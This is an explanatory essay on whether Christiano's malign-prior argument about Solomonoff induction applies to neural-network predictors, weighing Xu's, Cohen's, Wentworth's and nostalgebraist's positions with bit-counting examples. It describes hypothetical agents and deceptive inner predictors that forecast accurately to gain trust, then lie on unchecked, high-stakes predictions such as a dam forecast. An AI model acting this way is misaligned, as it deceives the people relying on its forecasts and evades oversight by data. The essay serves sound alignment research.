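# Do malign-prior arguments about ideal induction apply to neural network predictors?

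## What is a malign prior?

A prior is the set of probabilities a predictor assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data. The prior is malign if, after the predictor updates on data, much of the probability rests on hypotheses containing agents who predict accurately in order to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea in a 2016 blog post on Solomonoff induction, the best-known mathematical ideal of learning from data. Much of the debate has taken place on the web forum LessWrong, where the index page *Malign Prior Arguments* collects later variations. People still dispute whether the argument works. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* opens with the writer's complaint that it never made sense to them, while Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*,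 came to take it more seriously but kept "many reservations".

### Weighing hypotheses

A predictor assigns probabilities to the next piece of data given the data so far. One kind of predictor keeps a list of hypotheses, each a candidate way of generating the data, and takes a weighted average of their predictions. A hypothesis's weight before any data arrive is its prior probability. Its likelihood is the probability it gave to the data that were then observed. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior probabilities, which become the new weights.

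Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. The first assigns a probability of 0.9 to the next digit being a 1, and the second assigns 0.3, so their joint prediction is 0.6. If the digit is a 1, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis. If both assign the same probabilities to the following digit, the joint prediction rises to 0.75.

The prior matters most when hypotheses fit the data equally well. Suppose two programs, 900 and 1,000 bits long, both reproduce the data perfectly, and the prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Their likelihoods are equal, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, which favour the shorter program by 2^100 to 1, or roughly 10^30 to 1. The advantage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the odds, here 100.

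Bits are a convenient unit because they measure evidence as well as program length. Probabilistic forecasts are usually scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In base 2, guessing a binary digit at even odds gives a loss of one bit, and a correct prediction made with certainty gives a loss of zero. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that the losses along a sequence add up to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the whole sequence. Hypotheses, including those that contain an agent, can therefore be compared by adding each one's length to its total log loss, with the lower sum favored. If the 1,000-bit program predicts every digit correctly with certainty and the 900-bit program guesses at even odds, the two are equally probable after 100 digits. After ten more digits, the longer program is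 about a thousand times more probable.

### The universal prior

That leaves open which hypotheses go on the list and how much weight each should have. Ray Solomonoff's answer, published in 1964, was to include every program. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer when someone gives it the right instructions, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p, with length ℓ(p) in bits, is 2^(−ℓ(p)). The universal prior gives a sequence x the total chance of all the programs that would produce it:

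M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) states the formula for a machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the sum doesn't count the same flips twice. The ideal predictor computes M exactly for each possible continuation and rescales the results to add up to one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the example of someone who has seen 0101 and wants to predict the next digit. They would compute M(01010) and M(01011), then divide each by their sum.

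The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves. The shortest program for x contributes its own term to M(x), so sequences with low complexity get high probability. For this reason, many people read the universal prior as a precise form of Occam's razor. As Xu stresses, the formula depends on a program's length and not its running time, so a program that runs for a trillion years gets the same weight as one of equal length that finishes at once. The prior can therefore give weight to hypotheses that simulate whole universes.

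The scheme is attractive because it guarantees a bound on total loss. Sterkenburg proves that, on any sequence, the combined predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most −log w, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. If a 900-bit program generates the data, the ideal predictor loses at most 900 bits in total, however long the sequence runs. The bound holds because M(x) is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. But the bound doesn't determine which predictions the losses fall on.

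Program length also depends on the machine. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This is the invariance theorem, but the constant can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two programs. The 1,000-bit program from the example could shrink to 800 bits on another machine while its rival stays at 900, and the odds of 2^100 would then favor the first program instead of its rival. Sterkenburg notes that the difference between two machines on a given sequence can be arbitrarily large if the machines are chosen after seeing the sequence. There are infinitely many universal priors, and the phrase "the universal prior" assumes a particular choice of machine.

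M is uncomputable. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes the best available substitute: run all programs in parallel, and whenever one prints x, add its weight to a running total. The total climbs towards M(x), but we generally can't tell how far it still has to go, because a program that hasn't printed x yet may still do so. A cleverer method would not help, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg shows this by adapting an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every digit.

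### Training a network, and inductive bias

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. These are unrelated to the weight of a hypothesis in a prior. In a language model, the formula takes in the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

Training begins from random numbers. The developers run some text through the network, score its forecasts by log loss, and calculate for each number how steeply the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Then every number moves a small step against its slope:

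new value = old value − step size × slope.

The procedure, gradient descent, repeats this on fresh text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* describes the industrial version as simple update rules run for millions of steps over billions of parameters and trillions of tokens.

The ideal predictor and the network share a scoring rule but search differently. Gradient descent adjusts a single setting of the network's parameters rather than keeping a list of rival programs with a probability for each. A setting that would predict better may be unreachable by small steps that reduce the loss, in which case training does not find it, however short its description.

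The text also doesn't determine which function the network learns. As UK AISI puts it, infinitely many functions match the training data and diverge elsewhere. The choice among them depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. In a network, the sources of this bias include the architecture, the optimiser that carries out the updates, the order of the data and the way text is cut into tokens. The ideal predictor's inductive bias is the universal prior, which one can write down. Researchers have to measure a network's bias, because it results from many engineering choices and nobody specifies it directly.

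Lang sees an interesting analogy between running random code on a universal machine and placing random parameters in an architecture. He leaves open whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian updating closely enough to complete the analogy. Wan and Mei claim to prove that training a language model approximates the universal prior. Their construction treats the trained network, together with a compressed copy of the text, as a program, and then builds the network into the universal machine so that the network's length is not counted. Sterkenburg objects that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine on which it counts as an approximation, and this objection seems to apply here. Because that description fits every computable predictor, it cannot show that networks inherit a particular defect of the universal prior. Showing this would require knowing which solutions a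 network's actual bias favours.

### How a malign hypothesis differs from a mistaken one

A malign hypothesis contains an agent that predicts accurately to gain influence, and predicts falsely when that serves its interests. Ordinary errors are unrelated to anyone's interests. For example, a hypothesis fitted to ten dry years of river levels will fail in a flood because the data did not establish how the river behaves in one. To illustrate the malign case, Xu gives the contrived example of people using a prediction to decide which program to write and run next. An agent able to shift that prediction might bring a program that shares its values, or even itself, into our world.

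Such an agent would wait because a lie that is checked against data loses it most of its influence. Suppose a malign hypothesis and a direct predictor, one that models the data with no agent choosing the output, have equal posterior weight. The agent then lies, so the malign hypothesis gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an outcome that the direct predictor considers nearly certain. If that outcome appears in the data, the malign hypothesis loses weight relative to the direct predictor by a factor of about a thousand, or ten bits. But some important predictions are never checked, or are checked only after someone has acted on them. If the agent lies only on one of these, it loses no influence that it still needs. Until then, the two hypotheses make the same forecasts and have the same likelihood, so more checked data cannot separate them, and only a difference in their priors can.

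The prior penalizes a program that predicts truthfully for N steps and then deceives if the switch is written into its code, because that program must be longer than one that only predicts truthfully. Specifying an arbitrary N of around a million takes about 20 bits, which alone makes the deceptive program about a million times less likely. Xu replies that the switch need not be written into the code. The program can specify a world whose agents decide to predict well and later to deceive, and their decision adds nothing to the program's length. Xu is right about the decision, but specifying the world and the rule for reading predictions out of it also takes bits. The case against the ideal predictor depends on whether the total is less than the length of an equally accurate direct predictor, which Xu's reply does not establish.

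### Three versions of the worry

The phrase "malign prior" now covers three situations that have this pattern in common and rest on different premises.

In Christiano's original argument, a short program simulates a world by specifying simple physics, a starting state and an output channel, which determines the part of the world to read as the prediction. Intelligent beings evolve in that world, work out that a predictor elsewhere may be reading that part, and make it match the predictor's data until deceiving the predictor benefits them. They arise without anyone designing them, because the predictor considers every program and does not penalize long running times.

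The version of the argument closest to present-day machine learning involves an inner reasoner, a goal-directed process inside the network that works out what to predict. Gradient descent selects for accurate prediction, and such a process might be one way to achieve it. If the process has a goal other than accurate prediction, and predicts well in training only to further that goal, the network is a deceptive predictor. UK AISI names this as the worst case of a bad inductive bias: a model that behaves just like an aligned one in training and actively pursues harmful goals after deployment. This version doesn't involve a simulated universe, but it does require that such a process fits into the network, that small updates can lead to it, and that the network's inductive bias favors it over a direct predictor.

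In the remaining version, the predictor has no hidden aim. It is knowledgeable, tries to forecast its next input, and considers where its inputs come from. It may conclude that beings with something to gain would run many simulations of a system whose outputs matter, and that it is probably inside one of them. It then predicts what those simulators would show it next, which may differ from what happens in the real world. The predictor only has to believe in the simulators; no program has to run them. The danger therefore grows with the predictor's ability to reason, whatever prior it started from.

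Evidence against one version of the argument can leave the others unaffected. A network that does a fixed, modest amount of computation per token cannot run a universe in which civilisations evolve. This is strong evidence against simulated worlds inside the network, but a deceptive predictor may need only a compact planner. A proof that the universal prior is harmless would not show that networks are harmless, because their biases have a different source. And a training method that never produced hidden aims could still produce an honest predictor that reasons its way to a false belief about who is watching.

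## How could agents inside hypotheses come to control an ideal predictor?

In a 2016 post, Christiano imagines that people in the year 2020 record a camera's output, condition the universal prior on the recording, and use the resulting forecasts to make economically significant decisions. The shortest program that predicts the recording directly is fairly long, because it has to specify the laws of physics, the camera's location in the universe, and how light on the sensor becomes digits. Even picking out Earth from among the planets takes a fair number of bits. Christiano argues that a shorter program could therefore produce the same digits by simulating a different world.

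A related argument had already appeared on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, last revised in March 2016, describes a superintelligence that runs many copies of an AI. The AI can't tell whether it is one of the copies and concludes that it probably is. The page credits Christiano with noticing the problem and Rolf Nelson with a less general precedent. Christiano commented on Arbital that many people had probably seen the issue before he wrote about it, and that he didn't think researchers should focus on it for now. In Christiano's 2016 post, by contrast, the agents are inside the hypotheses and gain weight through ordinary updating.

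### A shorter route through another language

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an invented language, python^10, to show how running a program indirectly can make it shorter. The language works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter and digit outside quoted text ten times in a row, and the machine deletes any that don't meet this requirement. Python's exec command runs a program written as quoted text, which is exempt from the rule. Typing exec takes forty keystrokes, so a program of 1,000 letters takes about 1,040 keystrokes through exec, compared with 10,000 directly. Nearly every shortest program in python^10 therefore uses exec. Without exec, the shortest way to write a sufficiently complicated program would be to write an interpreter for some other language first.

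The detour can also bypass safeguards. If the designers of python^10 had built in a protection that Python lacks, the shortest programs would all run inside exec, where the protection doesn't apply.

In the universal prior, a simulated world could serve as the interpreter. Xu considers four programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third our universe from the beginning of time. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and reads the typing from their simulation.

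A program that simulates our whole universe may be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe's initial state may be much simpler to describe than the Earth. It would take far longer to run, but a long running time adds little to a program's length. "Run for 10^(10^10) steps" is a short instruction, while an arbitrary ten-thousand-digit number takes about 33,000 bits to write down. However, the program must also find one person at one keyboard in that universe, which takes many bits. A different universe with simpler laws could give a shorter program overall if the typed text is easy to find there. The analogy with exec is weakest here, because Python comes with exec built in, whereas a simple universe would not ordinarily contain a convenient copy of our data. Christiano claims that agents would have a motive to put one there.

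### From a simple world to a false prediction

Some worlds take very few bits to describe. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule about living neighbors determines every cell's next state. The rule fits in a few bytes of code but can produce very complex patterns. Christiano expects that even Turing machines (simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape) with two to four internal states can run worlds hospitable to life.

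Given enough time, evolution in some of these worlds would produce agents with preferences. Almost any preference gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, so Xu expects agents to control more and more of a hospitable world as it runs. The program doesn't have to be longer for this to happen.

The agents would eventually understand their own physics, and might notice that it has an extremely short description in some formal language. A prior built on that language gives their world considerable weight, so digits read from their world influence the forecasts of anyone who uses that prior. The agents can't see which part of their world supplies the digits, but they can rank the possible output channels by simplicity. In Xu's example, the agents are humans, and the universal prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic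 meter of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron, but the program is so complicated that it has almost no weight. Agents in the Game of Life might do better to control cells near the initial live pattern, because a rule for reading those cells is short. They could also use many channels at once. Each extra bit in a rule's description halves its weight, so controlling a few small regions might give them most of the influence they could ever have.

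To gain weight in a particular predictor, the agents must write that predictor's data into those regions. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's account of how they would choose the data. They search the universes they care about for places where someone is making an important decision using a version of the universal prior that favors the agents' own world. They pick one at random, with better odds for more important places, and probably run simulations to work out what data the predictor there will receive. If they pick our camera and the program reads one of their channels, the program prints our recording and keeps its weight while less accurate hypotheses lose theirs.

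Christiano suspects that some of the agents would keep predicting accurately forever. He thinks most would have an agenda and would eventually distort a prediction to serve it, giving up some of their weight in exchange for influence over a decision.

### The anthropic update

The agents only want influence, so they can ignore sequences that nobody acts on and predictors whose priors give their world little weight. Probabilities must add up to one, so a forecaster who ignores all but one in a million equally likely cases can give each remaining case a million times as much probability. If the agents instead tried to predict every possible sequence, they would do badly at most of them. As Xu notes, no method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible distributions over sequences.

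This narrowing is called the anthropic update because anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from one's own existence as an observer. The agents reason as if they exist inside someone's predictor. If they do, its prior probably favors worlds like theirs, so they can infer something about the machine that defines the prior. Someone probably also cares about the forecasts, and from this the agents can infer where to look for the predictor. They may be wrong about this, but they lose little by assuming it, because they can have influence only if it is true.

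A direct predictor of our camera doesn't get this advantage automatically. Its program has to pick out the camera by a physical description, and a camera that guides important decisions is no easier to describe than any other place on Earth. Christiano made this comparison in a later discussion and estimated the agents' advantage at about a quadrillion to one, or 50 bits.

### Counting the bits

Xu guesses how much information it would take to specify such a hypothesis, using the Game of Life as an example. Programmers have written the game in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. A friend of Xu's who writes very short programs as a hobby thinks the 6-byte version contains about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that samples one cell at long intervals. He estimates a total of about 16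 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits). The 8-byte figure seems the most speculative. Xu supports it with a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but both are very far from intelligent life.

For the anthropic update, Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given civilization. The agents gain 20 to 30 bits by ignoring the others. If one decision in a thousand is important enough to target, they gain another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40.

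We can compare this gain with the length of the agents' program. Let D be the length in bits of the shortest direct predictor of our data, W the length of the program that specifies the agents' world and output channel, and g the number of bits gained by targeting. Suppose the agents start from something close to the universal prior, in which our data have a probability of about 2^(−D). (Whether agents in a computable world could approximate that prior well enough is itself disputed.) After targeting, they write our data with a probability of about 2^(g−D). The comparison is then:

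malign hypothesis: W + D − g bits; direct predictor: D bits.

D appears on both sides, so the malign hypothesis has more weight only if g exceeds W. On Xu's figures, g is 30 to 40 bits and W is at least 80. The direct predictor therefore outweighs the malign hypothesis by at least 40 bits, a factor of about a trillion. These guesses don't support Xu's conclusion that agents probably control a non-trivial share of the prior.

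Xu also relies on a guess that, before an important decision, the predictor's data include at least a million bytes of information showing that someone is using the universal prior, that the decision matters, and that a particular machine defines the prior. Every program that fits the data must therefore be at least that long. A world with agents takes up at most a thousand of those bytes, leaving the rest to specify features that make the agents more likely to target this decision. But the direct predictor has to account for the same million bytes, so this information favors the agents only to the extent that targeting supplies some of it without lengthening the program. If targeting supplied one part in ten thousand, it would shorten the program by 800 bits, more than the 400 bits needed to specify a 50-byte world. Xu doesn't estimate that proportion. His two guesses cover overlapping facts,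 but one is about 40 bits and the other is 8 million bits.

Christiano's estimates are more favorable to the agents. He thought it plausible that agents trying to influence the prior have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. That corresponds to a penalty of 20 to 30 bits, less than the 50 bits he thought they would gain by targeting an important camera. He has since agreed that the outcome depends entirely on such constants.

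Christiano also argued that the agents' share of the weight should tend to grow as data arrive. The agents base their forecasts on the mixture of data that occurs across all the places where someone uses the universal prior for an important decision. No forecaster can have a lower average log loss across those places than one who uses the correct mixture, so on average the agents should gain weight relative to their rivals. They may still lose weight in any particular place, including ours, and the argument has to be weighed against the ideal predictor's guarantees when data are plentiful.

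### Objections and replies

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later turns malign must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replies that the agents' decision to deceive isn't written into the code. If so, removing the deception wouldn't shorten the program, and making the agents honest might even require extra code. However, if the agents would attempt the deception with a probability of only one in a thousand, the hypothesis still loses about 10 bits. Christiano considers that penalty significant but not huge, and expects the true probability to be higher.

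The agents might also be unable to control the simplest output channels. A simple rule for reading a cell in the Game of Life starts at the first step, long before any agents exist, so they can't change the first part of the output. Similarly, most of our universe is too far away for humans to influence. Christiano replies that direct predictors have the same difficulty. A program that predicts what someone types must start reading at a particular time and place, which is also complicated to specify. Some large numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a late start needn't add much complexity. A rule could instead wait for a signal that is unlikely to occur naturally.

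Other simple rules read a cell at every step, which gives agents far too little time to simulate Earth between readings. Xu suggests that the agents could finish the simulation first and broadcast the results later. If their physics doesn't let them change a cell that quickly, they would use the simplest channel they can control. These replies remove one reason for thinking that the malign hypothesis must be longer than the direct predictor, but they don't show that it is shorter.

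Simulating other universes could also take more computing power than it is worth to the agents. The universal prior does not penalize running time, but the agents would care about it because they could use that computing power for other things they value. Xu replies that the amount needed is relatively fixed and there are many universes to influence, and that agents with a great deal of computing power might find simpler universes easy to simulate. Christiano adds that a civilization could commit to the project with a probability of 1%, which reduces its weight by only about seven bits. However, the agents would need much more computing power if the target's data depended on precise historical details, because their simulation would then have to be very accurate.

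The effort is also pointless if nobody uses the universal prior. If humans recognize the danger and refuse to rely on the prior, agents elsewhere may expect other civilizations to do the same. Xu thinks this reasoning could fail if some civilizations don't notice the danger. A civilization with enormous computing power might start using a close approximation of the prior to make decisions as soon as someone discovered the idea.

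Agents with opposing aims would not necessarily cancel each other out, or give up because they expected to. Xu points out that their weights are unlikely to be equal. If one world's program is ten bits shorter than another's, it has about a thousand times the weight, so a single world might dominate a given version of the prior. Agents with different values would also care about different decisions. Even if 100 worlds had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the resources. They might also coordinate without contact, by reasoning about what the others would do. If agents with most of the weight did push equally hard in opposite directions, their combined forecast could be close to even odds, which would still be wrong whenever the true answer was nearly certain.

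### What can the agents know about their output channel?

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued that the agents could not know how to influence the output. He considered Turing machines that run a world on their work tapes and write predictions on a separate output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing written there can affect what the agents observe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some circumstance, an equally likely machine runs the same world and writes a 0 instead, and the agents would have exactly the same experiences in both.

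Suppose there are 80 output instructions, and each could be to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even if the agents know everything else about the machine, they face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, or about 10^38. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because no observation could distinguish between these possibilities. The chance of guessing the whole set correctly is about 2^-127, a penalty of about 127 bits, which is more than three times the gain from Xu's targeting guesses.

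If the agents believe that someone is running their world to make predictions, they can infer that its output has matched that person's data so far. Cohen thinks this gives them a reason not to interfere with the output, since a wrong prediction could end the simulation. He also doubts that they should focus on simple, conspicuous places. If the output came from such a place, a much simpler machine could probably produce it, and their own world would have comparatively little weight.

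Christiano accepted that the agents would never learn the output rule or get any feedback. But he pointed out that none of Cohen's 3^80 possibilities would read the data from a camera either. In a Game of Life world, for example, reading a recording from a hard drive would take a lot of extra code to find the drive and interpret its magnetization. That much extra code could more easily read something that agents had designed to be found, such as a single cell over consecutive steps or a signal in the highest-energy events in the universe. As an arbitrary illustration, he supposed that 2^(−1000) of all output rules read a particular camera and 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events. Agents who controlled those events would have a 400-bit advantage on this part of the comparison. They could also send the same message through many channels and ignore any they couldn't control.

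The agents don't need to know which signal the program reads as a 1. If they guess wrong, the program reverses every digit, its output fails to match the predictor's data, and it loses its weight. By the time of the important decision, the remaining programs have been reading the message correctly, so they will also read the false digit as the agents intended. This seems to answer Cohen's point about symmetry, but it doesn't establish that the agents would consider such an uncertain project worthwhile.

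Cohen objected that reasonable agents wouldn't make a random guess about something unknowable and then act as if the guess were true. Describing agents who would do so takes extra bits. Christiano replied that agents who want influence would choose the best strategy available, so they should do at least as well as they would by guessing at random.

Cohen also argued that a program could make the anthropic update without containing any agents. It could look for data that someone is using to make an important decision with the universal prior, and predict those data. It would have the same advantage as the malign hypothesis but would contain no agent with a motive to deceive. Christiano thinks this program would be too long because it would have to describe the universal prior in the language that defines the prior, which takes more code than describing a simple universe. The agents can work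 out that description themselves, so it doesn't add to the length of their program. Cohen thinks the agents face the same inefficiency, and that simple worlds might produce the required computation without agents at least as often as they produce intelligent life.

The dispute then depends on whether it takes fewer bits to specify "an important prediction" or "an output that agents in a simple world control". If the agents' output takes fewer bits, the agents control the important predictions. Neither Christiano nor Cohen calculated the two lengths, and they have different intuitions about which is shorter.

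## Does the argument hold for the ideal predictor?

Christiano and Cohen's dispute depends on program lengths that neither of them could calculate. Sterkenburg's limit on the ideal predictor's total loss holds whatever those lengths are, for any data with a computable source. Some people think this limit refutes the malign-prior argument.

### The limit on total loss

Let μ be the true source of the data, meaning the rule that gives the real probability of each next digit, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. The universal prior includes this program. Once the machine has the program, it can use further coin flips to choose each digit with the right probability. The chance that random flips produce a sequence x is therefore at least the chance of hitting on the program, 2^(−K(μ)), times the chance that the program then produces x:

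M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

Taking the negative logarithm in base 2 of both sides gives:

−log M(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the ideal predictor's total log loss on x. The first term on the right is the loss from predicting with the true source, μ. The ideal predictor's excess loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits plus a constant that depends on the choice of machine.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the data with no randomness. A predictor that used this program would lose nothing, so the ideal predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, so it can make at most about 1,000 such mistakes, however long the data continue. Over a million digits, it is right at least 99.9% of the time. Each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 1 in 1,000, it loses about ten bits, which can happen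 at most about 100 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states the limit as a bound on the sum of the probabilities given to wrong digits, which is at most K(μ) ln 2, or about 693 in this example.

Even a predictor that knows a random source will sometimes guess wrong, so we have to compare its probabilities with the ideal predictor's. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives Solomonoff's original theorem that the expected squared differences between these probabilities add up to at most half of K(μ) ln 2. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, that limit is about 347. Raising a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.01 to the sum, so agents who wanted to influence close decisions could make almost 35,000 such changes without exceeding the limit.

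### Why one mistake can be enough

The theorem limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long and a malign hypothesis is 990 bits long, so the malign hypothesis starts with about 1,000 times the weight. Both predict the first million digits correctly, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. The next digit records whether a dam holds when engineers fill the reservoir. The dam will fail, but the agents predict that it will hold. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the ideal predictor gives the dam's failure a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

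Before the dam fails, the predictor can have lost at most about 990 bits, because a 990-bit program has predicted everything correctly. The failure adds about ten bits of loss and removes the malign hypothesis, but only after the engineers have filled the reservoir. The harm therefore occurs even though the total loss stays within the theorem's 1,000-bit limit.

Other predictions are never checked against data. If the engineers ask for forecasts about two dam designs and build only one, nobody finds out whether the forecast for the rejected design was right. Agents could lie about the rejected design every time without losing weight. Unchecked cases are important predictions that people either never check, like this one, or check only after acting on them.

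One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* thought the error bound answered worries about hypotheses with goals of their own. Another replied that such hypotheses can have very low average error and still choose when to make a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound excludes them. The first commenter cited the bound again, but that doesn't answer the objection about timing.

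### Would enough data solve the problem?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued against *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* in a review of the post. In the long run, no computable method predicts any computable world better than the ideal predictor, so agents inside a hypothesis can't keep making false predictions without losing all their influence. Wentworth concluded that the problem must go away if people supply enough data before asking for any output, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

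The guarantee requires the data to come from a computable source, which may not be the case in a world that contains the ideal predictor or reacts to its outputs. For example, someone could build a device that reads each prediction and does the opposite, and the predictor would keep failing. A forecast can also cause what it predicts, as when predicting a bank run starts one. Wentworth therefore sees the ideal predictor as malign in particular environments, where it already fails for other reasons. He expects the malign agents to stop being a problem once researchers have a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

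Christiano replied that agents could still cause harm if people can't get feedback on some important decisions and the agents can recognize which ones. The agents would then make false predictions only for those decisions. He agreed that malignness doesn't matter if people get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a catastrophe.

Wentworth liked this account, but thought the main issue was whether people can tell which answer is correct. He argued that if they can do this for every class of question the agents could recognize, they can include such questions in the data and remove the malign hypotheses in advance. Christiano replied that people would also have to find the right questions beforehand, because otherwise the first such question could be fatal. He thought a first wave of failures was more realistic, with many systems meeting such questions at about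 the same time.

Christiano's reply seems correct for the ideal predictor, because more data can't correct a lie about something that never appears in the data. But Wentworth's argument narrows the danger, since agents can't repeatedly mislead people about questions whose answers soon enter the data.

Christiano also conceded that the problem probably wouldn't matter much in practice. It arises when the agents inside the prior are much more capable than whoever relies on it, and he thinks people should avoid that situation anyway. A system with limited resources is trying to be as smart as it can with them, so it is using them badly if it runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself. Deleting the malign hypotheses wouldn't fix this, because the system would then be even less capable. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objects that a predictor could be misled by reasoning about such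 agents without running them. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

Part of the theory that Wentworth hoped for now exists. Such a theory is difficult because a predictor inside the world may have to predict events that depend on its own predictions. For example, if a program receives a prediction of what it will print and then prints the opposite, no definite prediction can be right.

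A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random. Given a program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a probability p, it answers whether the program will print 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle may answer at random and there is no contradiction.

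*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct idealized agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. For the agents' predictions to converge to the truth, their hypotheses must include the actual universe with the agents in it, a condition called having a grain of truth. The ordinary universal prior doesn't meet this condition, because it includes only computable hypotheses and the ideal predictor is not computable. The paper shows that its agents meet the condition while still considering every computable universe, so they can make accurate predictions even when the world contains others like them.

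This repairs the guarantee in many of the cases that Wentworth treated as exceptions, but it doesn't seem to remove the malign hypotheses. The agents' predictions converge on what they go on to observe, which gives no protection when a prediction is never checked. Their prior also still favors simple universes, including those with manipulative inhabitants. Christiano had already said in his reply to Wentworth that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle seemed to leave an identical problem.

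### Can the agents work out what to influence?

In 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different objection. The agents live in worlds that programs produce, so everything in those worlds is computable. Because the universal prior is not computable, the agents can't compute it or simulate anyone who is using it.

At most, the agents can simulate people who use a computable substitute for the universal prior. But people who choose a substitute for practical use want answers in a reasonable time, so they would probably prefer one that favors fast programs. Such a substitute would give little weight to the agents' world, which is a very slow program because it has to run a whole universe before producing anything useful. According to nostalgebraist, the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and they can't influence the practical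 substitutes that they can reason about.

Even if a substitute gave their world some weight, the agents would have trouble simulating its users. The users' machine would be running the agents' world, so the agents' simulation of those users would contain a copy of the agents' own world, which would contain another simulation, and so on. Each level would also have to run irrelevant galaxies and unrelated programs, so each copy would run further behind the one outside it. By the time the agents saw the machine read a digit from their world, the corresponding moment would be far in their own past. They might save time by inferring what will happen instead of simulating it, but they would have to forecast a foreign civilization's future over an enormous period to choose the best false prediction.

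One commenter replied that influencing a search can take much less computation than carrying it out. Suppose a government asks ten experts for advice. One of them can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without simulating the government. Someone objected that the other nine could do the same. The commenter answered that this makes the situation a game, and people can play games well even though each player has to think about the others.

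A similar point applies to chess programs. A player has to predict the opponent's moves, which depend on what the opponent expects the player to do. No program can follow this reasoning to the end of most games. Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search examine some continuations and estimate the rest. The commenter noted that they play quite well even if they treat the later moves as random. The agents might likewise treat the deeper levels of their simulation very roughly.

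nostalgebraist doubted that rough treatment would be good enough, because leaving out a small effect can sometimes change the whole answer. Air moving past a wing forms a thin layer at the surface, and engineers who ignore the layer will be badly wrong about the forces on the wing, however thin it is. An approximate prior that contains agents who use a cruder approximation, which contains agents who use a cruder one still, might behave quite differently from the ideal. The commenter agreed that the malign-prior argument would fail if this comparison were right, but thought it probably wasn't.

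Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two defenses of Solomonoff prediction conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge. The first defense is that the choice of machine matters less and less as data accumulate, because different universal priors converge. The second answers the objection that the prior is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Since these approximations may not converge, the agents can't assume that what they learn about one will hold for another.

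Another commenter replied that a reflective oracle might prevent the agents from sending any message, although it might seem to help them by letting programs contain predictors that reason about those same programs. If the agents try to defy the oracle's prediction of their behavior, their outputs would be random, like the contrary program's. If they try to do what it predicts, many different predictions could come true, and the oracle's definition doesn't determine which one it will give.

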